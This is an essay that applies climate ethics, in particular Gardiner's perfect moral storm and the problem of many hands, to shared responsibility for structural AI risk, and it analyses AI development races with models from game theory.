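# Climate change ethics as a model for diffuse responsibility for structural AI risk

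## Why compare responsibility for AI risk with responsibility for climate change?

Climate change is the most studied case of a serious harm that very many people cause and nobody intends. People burn fuel to heat their homes, travel and make things to sell. The carbon dioxide builds up in the air over decades and centuries, and much of the damage falls on people who live elsewhere or are not yet born. Climate ethics is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with who is responsible for this harm and what they ought to do about it.

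Ordinary moral thinking is poorly suited to climate change. The philosopher Dale Jamieson has argued that such thinking starts from one identifiable person intentionally harming another, and climate change involves no such pair. *Collective responsibility for climate change* (Hormio, 2023), an overview of the debate, lists Jamieson among several theorists who think the problem may need new moral tools. Another is Stephen Gardiner, who calls climate change a "perfect moral storm".

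Some writers describe part of the risk from AI in terms similar to those used for climate change. Companies and governments compete to develop AI, and competition can lead careful people to take chances they would otherwise avoid. If a disaster followed, investigators might find no single culprit, only many people who had each done roughly what their position required. Whether climate ethics can help identify who is responsible depends on how closely this kind of risk resembles climate change.

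### Structural risk

The idea of structural risk from AI goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) for the website Lawfare. Most analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. In cases of misuse, somebody uses AI unethically, for instance by faking a video of a politician or turning a drone into a flying bomb. In an accident, the system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in the chain of causes, and so to remedies aimed at that step, such as punishing the user or making the software more reliable. Structural risk comes from earlier causes, such as the incentives and competition surrounding a technology, rather than from one malicious user or one malfunction.

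Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system in 1914 as an illustration. Armies moved by rail on interlocking timetables, so a government that wanted to mobilise had to decide quickly and mobilise everything or nothing. On one prominent reading, the First World War grew largely out of defensive decisions and uncertainty, and these constraints helped to cause and widen it. The railways worked as their builders intended, and the harm did not depend on anyone misusing them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe admit that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the example only has to show how a technology could do damage in this way.

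AI may change the situation in which people make decisions. Suppose that better data processing lets one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines. The second state can no longer count on being able to strike back, so in a crisis it has a reason to strike early, even if its aims are purely defensive. The resulting war need not involve autonomous weapons. Existing pressures also shape how people build and use AI. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the braking off. The engineers worried that an over-sensitive brake would make the car compare badly with competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking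 of cutting their unit.

A counterfactual test separates the structural view of risk from the misuse and accident views. The test is how far a risk would fall if one agent behaved differently. With misuse or accident, it is supposed to fall a good deal, because stopping the attacker or making the engineer more careful would make the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than to ask what set the snow moving.

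They assume this about many situations and do not claim to have measured it. The assumption concerns the level of risk, which is easy to confuse with the cause of a particular event. If the Uber engineers had left the brake on, that crash would probably not have happened. The structural claim is that other engineers under the same pressures would go on making similar choices, so the danger across the industry would hardly change. Both statements can be true, and they affect responsibility differently.

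*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues that structure is a perspective on risks, not a separate category alongside accidents and misuse. On this reading it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk. The Uber crash then counts as partly an accident and partly a product of incentives. A reader replied that even this was too kind to the engineers. In the reader's view, they had chosen looking good over safety, and had perhaps told themselves that it made little difference or that their jobs left them no choice. The reply is a useful reminder that structural causes do not settle whether anybody is to blame for a harm, even though pressure explains why people act as they do and sometimes excuses them.

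Both texts mention climate change. *Clarifications* uses the effect of fossil fuels on the climate as its example of harm from a technology that works as intended and that no single actor deliberately misuses. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list climate change, segregation and war as bad outcomes that can happen without anyone necessarily wanting them. They use these examples to argue that social scientists and historians, who study such outcomes, should join the engineers and ethicists working on AI policy. Neither text says how responsibility should be divided, but philosophers have addressed that question.

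### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson was among the first to describe the problem of many hands, in which a collective causes harm but nobody can reasonably hold any individual member responsible for it. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for its results.

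*The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) uses climate change as its worked example. It proposes defining the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that may be morally troubling. Some gaps are harmless, such as when nobody is to blame for a flood with purely natural causes. Whether a gap is troubling depends partly on why people assign responsibility, which varies with the kind of responsibility they have in mind.

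They distinguish two main kinds of responsibility. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, blameworthy or liable for what has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility means being the one who ought to ensure a good outcome or prevent a bad one. A later book by the same group divides these into five senses. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book counts accountability, blameworthiness and liability as backward-looking, and obligation and virtue (a readiness to take on obligations with good judgement) as forward-looking. The book describes a separate version of the problem of many hands for each sense, so when no one is responsible in one sense, someone may still be responsible in another.

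People can have a duty to prevent a harm even when no one can be blamed for it. To blame someone for a harm, one normally has to show that the person did something wrong and that the wrong was connected to the harm. With climate change, both are hard to show for any one emitter. But a duty to prevent future harm can rest on other grounds. The philosopher Henry Shue, whom Hormio discusses at length, bases some duties on the opportunity to help, which comes with a person's position or capacity, regardless of past fault. Suppose a dozen strangers on a beach see a swimmer in trouble, too far out for any of them to reach alone but within reach of a human chain. None of them caused the danger, but they ought to form the chain, and somebody ought to start organising it.

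The later book by van de Poel's group calls people in the strangers' position an "occasional collection", meaning a set of agents with no common aim who can nevertheless reasonably be expected to organise themselves to avoid a harm. Virginia Held similarly argued in 1970 that a group can be responsible for failing to cooperate when any reasonable person could see what had to be done and that the result would clearly be good. The beach case easily meets that condition. Climate policy meets it less well, since people disagree about which measures to take, and AI policy probably meets it less well still.

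Forward-looking responsibility can also be left unassigned. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, which applies the idea of many hands to AI, describes two varieties of the problem. In the backward-looking variety, something has gone wrong and nobody knows who is responsible. In the forward-looking variety, a task needs collective action, as with global warming, and everyone may agree that somebody should act while no particular person or body has the job. As one option, the later book suggests giving the job to whoever is best placed to do it. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the agent best placed to prevent one harm may neglect something more important by doing so. The objection has some force, since a capable agent could usually take on any of several tasks. Capacity alone therefore does not settle who should act, although it is still a reason to consider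 capable agents first.

Van de Poel and colleagues write that "nobody is (in some sense) responsible for climate change". An article at E-International Relations quotes this as the conclusion one may reach by thinking strictly in terms of individual responsibility, the approach behind proposals such as personal carbon budgets. The qualifier "in some sense" is important because many agents can have duties to act on climate change even if no individual is to blame for it.

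Piazza (2021), in *Collective Responsibility in the Cooperative Governance of Climate Change*, observes that economists have analysed climate change as a tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking more while all users share the damage, and that ethicists have analysed it as a problem of many hands. The economists' account explains why the harm occurs, while the ethicists' account concerns who is responsible when many people contribute to it. The concept of structural risk is like the economists' account in that it explains how incentives produce danger but leaves open who owes what.

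### Who has made the comparison, and for what

The comparison between AI and climate change serves at least three purposes in the literature, and they call for different likenesses.

*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* is about responsibility, and for that purpose the important likeness between AI risk and climate change is that both involve many people and it is hard to trace an outcome to any of them. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, describes the same difficulty in the first of its six types of risk, warning that there may be no single accountable party that is mainly to blame for a harm.

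*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge master's dissertation on how dangerous AI capabilities spread, contrasts two situations. In the first, powerful AI needs so much computing power that only a few visible companies can build it. In the second, smaller models, openly published models and cheap techniques for improving existing ones put dangerous capabilities within reach of many more people. Kembery thinks the nuclear bomb is the better comparison for the first situation and climate change for the second, where self-interested actors add to a risk that grows gradually and may then shift suddenly. This supports treating AI like climate change to the extent that capabilities have spread, but favours the nuclear comparison for the few leading companies.

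A third group of comparisons concerns institutions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention that Canada and France had just launched an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate science for governments. *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) asks for a similar panel under the United Nations, with an assessment perhaps every six months. Chatonsky, a company director who invests in AI firms, is mainly worried about humans losing control of highly capable systems, and the argument rests on the size and global reach of that risk. The argument would work just as well if a single company were the only source of the danger, so one can accept the case for a panel and still doubt that responsibility for AI risk is diffuse.

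### The argument from analogy

It is the first purpose, dividing responsibility, that needs the closest likeness. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Many agents contribute to structural AI risk, and each contribution is small beside the total.
2. No contributor is decisive. If any one of them behaved differently, the level of risk would stay about the same.
3. No contributor intends the harm.
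4. Climate change has the same three features, and because of them responsibility for it is shared among the contributors and is mainly forward-looking.
5. Therefore responsibility for structural AI risk is also shared and mainly forward-looking.

The first premise is a factual claim, and whether it is true depends on whom one counts. Users, investors, chip makers and the staff of AI companies together form a large group, but only a few companies train the most capable models.

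The second premise is also factual, and it can be true for two different reasons. A household's emissions don't noticeably change the climate because they are so small. A large company's withdrawal from a race might not change the outcome because a rival would take its place, however large the company's part was. So the second premise could hold for AI even where the first fails. It would then support the comparison less than it seems to, since much of the dispute in climate ethics over whether one person's emissions are wrong depends on how small they are. Even for climate change, the premise needs to be stated carefully. Hormio reports the argument that a state which cuts its emissions lowers the eventual harm, or the risk of it, whatever other states do, and so makes a difference without being decisive.

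The third premise is probably true of most people who work on AI, but people can be at fault for harm they foresee without intending it. Hormio describes emissions as an unintended "although foreseeable" side effect. Lawyers distinguish intention from recklessness, where someone knows there is a chance of harm and goes ahead, and from negligence, where someone should have known. Chatonsky points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a public statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority while leading one of the companies at the front of the field. His signature is not evidence that he intends harm, but it makes it difficult to argue that he is unaware of the risk. *TASRA* likewise separates harms that an institution willingly accepts as side effects of other goals from harms for which no one party is accountable.

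The fourth premise makes the main moral claim, which needs an argument because no measurement of AI risk could confirm it. Climate ethicists disagree about much of it. Some hold that individual emissions do harm in expectation, which would restore much of the backward-looking responsibility. Others, such as Darrel Moellendorf, reject duties based on historic emissions and consider only present capacity. These disagreements also apply to any conclusions carried over from climate change to AI.

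The conclusion that responsibility is shared also does not imply that it is shared equally. In a survey of 272 experts reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents assigned primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and those who govern it, but also gave deployers, infrastructure providers and users moderate to high responsibility for many risks. These are opinions about who should answer for a risk, not measurements of who causes it. The study also warns of an "accountability sink", in which shared responsibility ends up being held by nobody. It suggests that the other groups add further layers of protection without taking over the developers' role.

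## What is the perfect moral storm, and which parts of it recur in AI development?

In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, Gardiner (2006) tried to explain why people struggle to act on climate change even when they agree that it raises moral questions. He set aside the questions of how far emissions should fall and who should cut them, and argued that we might fail to act even if we knew the answers.

The name comes from Sebastian Junger's book about the *Andrea Gail*, a fishing boat caught in three storms at once. Gardiner thinks climate change similarly combines three obstacles, which he calls the global, intergenerational and theoretical storms. Together they leave people open to moral corruption, by which he means distorted ways of thinking and talking that stop us from seeing the problem properly.

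### Three features, across space and across time

The global and intergenerational storms come from the same three features of climate change: dispersed causes and effects, fragmented agency and inadequate institutions. These features produce the global storm across space and the intergenerational storm across time.

The first problem is spatial. Carbon dioxide from any source mixes into the atmosphere and affects the climate everywhere, so the damage is not confined to the emitter. The emitters are a vast number of people and organisations with no common body to decide for them, and no world authority can make countries keep an agreement. The usual analysis treats this as a tragedy of the commons, with countries as the users. Gardiner finds this analysis fairly encouraging because countries also deal with one another over trade and security, and could in principle agree on penalties that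 make cheating unattractive.

He then adds some complications. Countries do not know how badly climate change will hurt them, and a few may suspect they would gain from it, or at least lose less than their rivals. Fossil fuels support whole economies, so deep cuts in their use threaten powerful interests and the way ordinary people live. People can easily picture what they would lose by acting, but have only a vague idea of what they would lose by doing nothing. Finally, rich countries have emitted the most, while poor countries face the worst damage and have little power to hold the rich ones to account.

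The problem extends across time mainly because carbon dioxide lasts so long. Gardiner cites the climate scientist David Archer, who estimates from models that 17 to 33 per cent of fossil-fuel carbon will still be in the air after a thousand years, and about 7 per cent after a hundred thousand. The warming that people feel today comes mostly from past emissions, and the full effect of today's emissions will come later. By 2000, emissions had already committed the world to at least another 0.5°C of warming, on top of the 0.6°C already observed. People therefore notice the damage only when much more is on its way, and politicians who think about the next election have little reason to look that far ahead. Collective action is also harder across time than across space, because countries that exist at the same time might one day act together, whereas the living and the unborn never can.

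### Why later generations cannot bargain

Gardiner thinks the intergenerational storm is worse than an ordinary commons problem. To show why, he describes a simplified case, the Pure Intergenerational Problem, in which generations do not overlap. Each generation decides whether to pollute too much, takes the benefits itself and leaves the costs to those who follow. He makes two claims about it:

- Almost every generation would prefer that all generations hold back rather than that all overpollute.
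- Each generation, when its turn comes, does better for itself by overpolluting, whatever the others do.

The "almost" is needed because of the first generation, which has no predecessors and so would bear the burden of its own restraint without gaining from anyone else's. In an ordinary commons, by contrast, every user gains if all of them hold back. If the first generation pollutes, the second has no self-interested reason to hold back either, and the same is true of each later generation.

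The other difference is that nobody can fix the incentives. Neighbours who share a pasture can agree on fines, or one can offer to graze fewer cows if the other does the same. People who are not yet born cannot fine their predecessors, offer them anything in return for restraint, or repay them afterwards. A new institution can solve many commons problems, but it cannot bring these generations together to bargain. Gardiner accepts that real generations overlap, but says this complicates the analysis without removing the basic problem.

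Each generation that delays also makes things harder for the next by adding to the warming and leaving behind more fossil-fuel power stations. It may even push later generations into harming others. Suppose generation A does nothing, so that generation D crosses a dangerous threshold and has to burn more fuel to survive. D may be entitled to do so in self-defence, but generation F will suffer for it.

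The philosopher Gianfranco Pellegrino has questioned whether later generations add to the harm. He imagines an auditorium with a flat floor. Once the front row stands, everyone behind loses the view, so the back rows are no worse off if the middle rows stand too. By this analogy, only the first generation treats its successors unfairly. Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, replies that the climate is different because present and future emissions can still make warming much worse. His reply is convincing for climate change, but the auditorium may fit some kinds of AI harm better.

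### The theoretical storm and moral corruption

The theoretical storm concerns moral theory itself. According to Gardiner, even our best theories cope badly with scientific uncertainty, fairness between generations, the claims of animals and nature, and "contingent persons", people whose existence depends on what we choose now. Climate change raises all of these difficulties together.

Gardiner (2013) describes the practical effect in a short opinion piece. Most of us can see that it is wrong to risk a catastrophe for future people in return for modest benefits to ourselves. Getting from there to a detailed policy is much harder, and clever counterarguments easily distract us. Some economists argue, for instance, that we may move slowly because future people will be richer and can pay more. Gardiner asks whether they would still be richer after a climate catastrophe, and why they should pay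 to clean up our mess even if they were.

This is how the storms encourage moral corruption, of which Gardiner lists eight forms: distraction, complacency, unreasonable doubt, selective attention, delusion, pandering, false witness and hypocrisy. He examines only selective attention in detail in his 2006 article, but his other writing includes material on several others.

**Selective attention** means focusing on considerations that make inaction look excusable. A politician might talk often about uncertain forecasts and the burden of changing how people live, but seldom about the scientific consensus or people not yet born. Gardiner suspects that scholars do this too, for example when they use the commons model. That model assumes each country represents its future citizens as well as its present ones, which leaves out the conflict between generations and so suits the current generation.

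**Complacency** is easiest to see in Gardiner's dispute with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP's 2025 report found that global emissions had reached a new high, and gave a 10 per cent chance that warming would exceed 3.3°C under current policies. UNEP still denied that the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty since 2015, had failed, partly because projected emissions had fallen. In *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, Gardiner compares this to a sports coach who promised to win everything, has lost nearly every game, and claims credit for beating a couple of weak teams. UNEP's defence has some merit, since a lower projection is a real improvement if the treaty caused it. But Gardiner points out that the treaty's defenders need to argue for that link rather than assume it.

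Gardiner devotes an appendix of *A perfect moral storm*, the book that followed the article, to unreasonable doubt. He discusses "epistemic corruption" and scientific uncertainty in *State of Fear*, Michael Crichton's thriller, which casts doubt on global warming. Doubt can be convenient and still reasonable. Scientists are unsure how climate change will affect particular countries, and a government can say so honestly. The doubt becomes unreasonable when people use it to dismiss what the evidence establishes.

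**Hypocrisy** fits what Gardiner calls "shadow solutions", agreements that pay lip service to high ideals but deliver very little. In a treaty that took effect in 1994, all the major countries promised to protect the climate for present and future generations. When Gardiner wrote his opinion piece, global emissions were more than 40 per cent above their 1990 level. More recently, in *We Never Had Paris*, Gardiner (2026) asks whether the Paris Agreement was greenwashing on a planetary scale.

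Shahar and Schmidtz (2026), in *We never had Paris*, accept most of this but object to the name. They say a perfect storm sounds like a freak event, whereas global diplomacy normally fails on problems this hard. Gardiner replies that he never meant a freak event. He thinks the temptation to pass burdens on to others is a constant threat, and he expects problems like this to become more common. He also calls the storm a necessary but not sufficient part of the explanation for failure on climate change. Governments could also fail to agree on AI for ordinary reasons, so that failure would not by itself show that AI is a perfect moral storm.

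### Testing the storms against AI

Gardiner lists artificial intelligence as a plausible perfect moral storm, along with nuclear proliferation, long-lived nuclear waste and financial deregulation. He adds that real cases are often partial or impure, with only some of the storms present. AI could therefore belong on his list and still differ from climate change in ways that affect who is responsible.

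Much of the global storm carries over to AI. People in one country can use, copy or be harmed by a model trained in another, and no world authority can hold companies or states to a common standard. Countries with no leading AI company share the danger but have little say over it, much as poor countries do with emissions. Agency is less fragmented than in climate change, however, because only a few companies are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Most economies could also still run without the newest models, but not without fossil fuels. That advantage will shrink as businesses and governments come to depend on AI.

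The intergenerational storm looks weaker for AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difference in timing. Scientists expect the catastrophic risks of climate change later this century. Russell says the time scale for superhuman AI is harder to predict, so it might arrive "considerably sooner than expected".

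Forecasts of when AI might match people at most kinds of work range from the next few years to the middle of the century and beyond. Much of that range falls within the lifetimes of people alive today. These forecasts concern AI's capabilities, and serious harm might follow much later or never. Still, people building AI today can't safely assume that any harm would fall only on future generations.

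If the harm could come that soon, the reasons for being especially pessimistic about the intergenerational storm mostly no longer apply. The people who take the risk and the people exposed to it are alive at the same time, so they can bargain, pass laws and punish those who break them. Self-interest can also favour caution, because even the first generation would gain from its own restraint, unlike in the Pure Intergenerational Problem. The remaining difficulty is closer to the ordinary commons problem, although whether AI developers face that problem depends on what each of them stands to gain.

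People may not act responsibly even when the danger threatens them directly. In a chapter called "Saved by Disaster?", Gardiner examines the hope that abrupt climate change, which could arrive within decades, would act as a fail-safe by giving the present generation its own reason to act. He argues that the problem of passing burdens to later generations remains, and that a stronger motive for self-protection can conflict with concern for them. In his 2013 reply, Gardiner warns that worsening conditions could set off an "intergenerational arms race". A frightened generation may spend its effort protecting itself. Similarly, a government that fears dangerous AI within ten years might support international limits, or it might hurry to build the technology first.

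Some possible harms from AI are also slow. If people gradually handed important decisions to systems that nobody could later withdraw, they would get the convenience first and their descendants would bear most of the loss. This is much closer to the climate case. A sudden and permanent loss of control over AI would be different, and Pellegrino's auditorium fits it quite well. The generation that let it happen would wrong its successors very badly, but because later generations could not make things better or worse, there would be no long chain of generations each passing the problem on.

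Timing also changes what is wrong with institutions. Climate policy suffers because elected governments plan only a few years ahead, while the damage builds up over centuries. With AI, critics often say that governments move too slowly for a technology that may change greatly between elections. Institutions are inadequate in both cases, but they need different reforms. A body representing future generations might help with climate policy but do little to speed up AI regulation.

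### Is the theoretical storm stronger for AI?

The uncertainty about AI is probably deeper than the uncertainty about climate change, because AI experts dispute the mechanism of harm as well as the odds. Climate scientists disagree about how much warming to expect, but they agree on the mechanism and can attach probabilities to different outcomes. The UN report that Gardiner discusses gives projections at probabilities of 50, 66 and 90 per cent. Among AI experts, some worry most about systems that escape human control, others about war, and others about a slow weakening of institutions, while some doubt that AI poses any catastrophic risk. An expert who puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent is giving a personal judgement, and other informed people give very different figures.

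An essay for The Ethics Centre describes climate change as the stronger known risk and AI as a more uncertain one that could be dominant. It argues that we should prepare for both, and that acting on climate while largely ignoring AI is easy but unprincipled. This may be right, but the uncertainty makes it hard to say how much preparation is enough. Ethical theories that multiply each harm by its probability are little help when nobody can agree on the probability. If a theory instead requires us to avoid any serious chance of catastrophe, we still need to know why the chance counts as serious, and what to do if stopping is also dangerous.

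Other parts of the theoretical storm may be less severe for AI than for climate change. Moral philosophers struggle to say what we owe to people whose existence depends on our choices, but they have much less trouble with the duty not to endanger people who already exist. The more likely AI is to harm people alive today, the more familiar the moral question becomes, even if the facts remain unclear.

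### Are the arguments for building AI corrupt?

The philosopher Christopher Preston objected to Gardiner's warnings about geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the climate to counter global warming. Preston thought we should take researchers at their word when they say they do not want geoengineering to replace emissions cuts, and that talk of corruption puts well-meaning people on the defensive. Gardiner answered that his subject is public discourse, and that he cares more about how to fight corruption than about whom to blame for it. A sincere scientist may make an argument that governments then accept for bad reasons. So we can ask, without accusing anybody of lying, whether the public case for building AI is distorted.

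People often argue that advanced AI could speed up medicine and science, so delaying it would lead to more deaths. Cures would also help later generations, whereas the benefits of burning fossil fuels go mainly to the present one. Counting the cures but not the risks is selective attention, and so is counting only the risks. The argument could be correct if the benefits are large and a delay would do little for safety. It would be weaker if narrower systems could produce most of the cures.

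Defenders of AI development also say that predictions of catastrophe are speculative. Many people who deny climate change say something similar about climate science, but doubt about AI catastrophe is harder to call unreasonable because there is no comparable scientific consensus. A better test is whether people apply their doubts evenly. A company fails this test if it treats forecasts of danger as guesswork but forecasts of enormous benefit as fact.

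A third argument is that careful developers should stay ahead, since others would build the technology anyway. This may be a case of what Gardiner calls "creative myopia", in which someone gives strong moral reasons for a course of action, but those reasons support it only because the person has already ruled out better options from less worthy motives. Suppose an executive says safety requires her company to build the most capable model first. Safety might be an even stronger reason for binding rules on every company. She fits Gardiner's description if she dismisses such rules because they would hurt profits, but not if she has pressed hard for them and has good evidence that they will not come in time.

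Gardiner also criticises an argument for geoengineering research that he calls "Arm the Future". Its supporters say that we need the technology because politics has failed to cut emissions. They then picture governments using it wisely, with fair compensation and good oversight, as if the political failure had gone away. The case for careful developers can go wrong in the same way. Its supporters say that competition is too strong for anyone to stop, but then expect a leading company to slow down when the danger grows, even though it would still face the same competition. A large enough lead might give the company room to be careful, but supporters would have to show that such a lead can exist and last.

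These tests give us a reason to look harder at arguments that favour the people making them, but they can't show that an argument is false, since a claim may be both convenient and true. In the climate case, few victims can demand such scrutiny, because many are very poor and others are not yet born. Many of the people AI might harm are alive now, and plenty of them can vote, publish and sue. This should make corruption easier to expose in the debate over AI, provided companies let outsiders see enough to judge.

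### Kaas's perfect technological storm

In *The perfect technological storm*, the philosopher Marten Kaas (2024) borrows the image for a different worry about AI. He argues that three problems converge when machines take over decisions from people: it is often unclear how the machines reach their results, people trust them too much (automation bias), and it is hard to say who is responsible for what the machines do. Kaas thinks that together these problems lead people into "moral complacency", in which they give up responsibility for decisions they make with the help of AI. He draws on Brian Cantwell Smith's distinction between reckoning, or calculating power, and judgement, which involves ethical commitment. On this view, machines may be very good at reckoning but lack the commitment that judgement requires.

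Kaas's storm overlaps with Gardiner's in that both leave it unclear who is responsible. But moral complacency does not require many contributors. A single bank clerk can fall into it by rejecting every loan that a scoring system marks for rejection, without reading the applications. The bank could do a lot about this by training him or by buying a system that explains its scores. Neither measure would make competition between AI companies less dangerous, because their engineers could check every result from their own tools and still be in a race that none of them wanted.

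## Do AI developers face the same incentives as countries that emit?

Economists often explain the failure to cut emissions as a tragedy of the commons. Many people inside AI companies describe their own race in much the same way, saying that every company would rather go slower but would lose too much by slowing down alone. If they are right, a company's haste is largely a product of its situation. That situation is much less of an excuse for any company that would race even if the others slowed down.

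### A commons in numbers

Suppose ten countries each decide whether to emit. A country that emits gains 3, perhaps from cheap energy, but its emissions make each of the ten countries, including itself, lose 1. Emitting therefore leaves a country 2 better off than not emitting, whatever the other nine do, because it loses the same amount from their emissions either way. But if all ten emit, each gains 3 and loses 10, ending at minus 7, whereas each would end at 0 if none emitted.

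Each country is acting in its own interest when it emits. Each emission does 10 of damage in total, but the emitter bears only 1 of it. A country that holds back while the rest emit ends at minus 9, whereas it would end at minus 7 if it emitted too. Its restraint spares each of the others 1, but it gets nothing in return. A fine of more than 2 per emission would solve the problem, and all ten countries would have reason to vote for it if they trusted somebody to collect it.

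AI developers face some of the same incentives as countries that emit. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models three companies that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe would ruin all three, so a company that speeds up bears only part of the danger it adds, much like a country that emits. But Gan's companies are also competing for a prize. An AI company that finishes first may take customers and profits its rivals would have had, whereas a country that burns coal does not stop its neighbours from using the energy from their own.

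In Gan's model, the prize matters more than the shared danger. Racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. Racing carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, against about 4 per cent under the common rule. Removing the prize first closes more than nine-tenths of that gap. The prize's share of the gap depends on which factor is removed first, and averages 65 per cent over both orders. If racing carries only a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, that average falls to 44 per cent.

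These figures describe a scenario, and the 75 per cent comes from a worked example by forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes how fast the companies race, then sets the strength of competition to match. Gan therefore attributes to competition any speed that the other forces don't explain, even if a company goes fast simply because it doesn't believe in the danger.

### Three games between two developers

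A game with two developers, A and B, helps show what difference their preferences make. Each can restrain itself or race. In the tables below, 4 is a developer's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and A's number comes first.

The usual comparison is with a prisoner's dilemma, which is a commons problem with two players:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
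| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is better for developer A whatever developer B does, and the same is true for B, so both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. The remedy is an agreement that makes racing less attractive by penalizing it. A developer that restrains itself alone loses ground and may achieve little, so its main responsibility is to help bring about collective action, which is called a promotional duty. It can reasonably say that competition limits what it can do alone, but not if it also lobbies against the rules that would free it from that competition.

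The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them could leave to chase a hare:

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer A prefers restraint when developer B is restrained, and races only when it expects B to race, penalties may be unnecessary. The developers mostly need assurance about each other, which they can provide through public commitments and inspections. Each has a duty to make its intentions clear and to find out what the other intends. A developer that races because it assumed the worst about its rival without checking is more at fault than one caught in a prisoner's dilemma.

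In deadlock, the developers do not want restraint at all:

| Deadlock | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

As in the prisoner's dilemma, each developer prefers to race whatever the other does. But here each would also rather both race than both hold back, so neither would sign an agreement to slow down. Change has to come from law and liability, or from evidence that changes the developers' minds. The developers cannot blame competition for a choice they would have made without it. Governments that could stop them also have a larger share of the forward-looking responsibility, because the developers will not slow down on their own.

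Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, warns against assuming that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he imagines a country that puts the risk of human extinction at 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. The country has good reason to race if its rival is racing. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, and winning may not be worth that.

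The result depends on how much the country values winning. Suppose it values extinction at 0, a world its rival leads at 50, a shared world at 75 and a world it leads itself at 100. If the rival holds back, restraint is worth 67.5 (90 per cent of 75) and racing is worth 50. If the rival races, restraint is worth 20 and racing is worth about 35, assuming each is equally likely to finish first. The game is therefore a stag hunt, because the country does better to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races.

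If the country thinks a world led by its rival would be as bad as extinction, that world is worth 0 and the shared world, halfway between, is worth 50. Mutual restraint is worth only 45, while racing against a restrained rival is worth 50, so the country is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it instead keeps the original values but sees no risk of extinction, it gains nothing from mutual restraint and is worse off for the delay, so it would rather both sides raced, as in deadlock. Two countries or companies can therefore be in different games even when they face the same technology.

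Even a competitor that takes the danger seriously may ignore it once it expects its rival to continue. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a situation in which a catastrophe harms a developer equally whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when the developer compares going first with going second. The developer then chooses based on its fear of coming second. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

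*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the usual case for racing amounts to a prisoner's dilemma, but disputes the assumption that a rival's behaviour is fixed. It argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race too. A country that accounts for this effect and the added danger may find that racing is against its own interest.

### How much safety would racing teams give up?

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), shows how the pressure to win affects precautions. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

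A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Enmity, *e*, is 0 if the team does not mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives:

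*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*.

With *μ* at 1, two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, the chance is 80 per cent. If the two rivals' enmity (*e*) falls to one half, they choose complete safety. A higher *μ* also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

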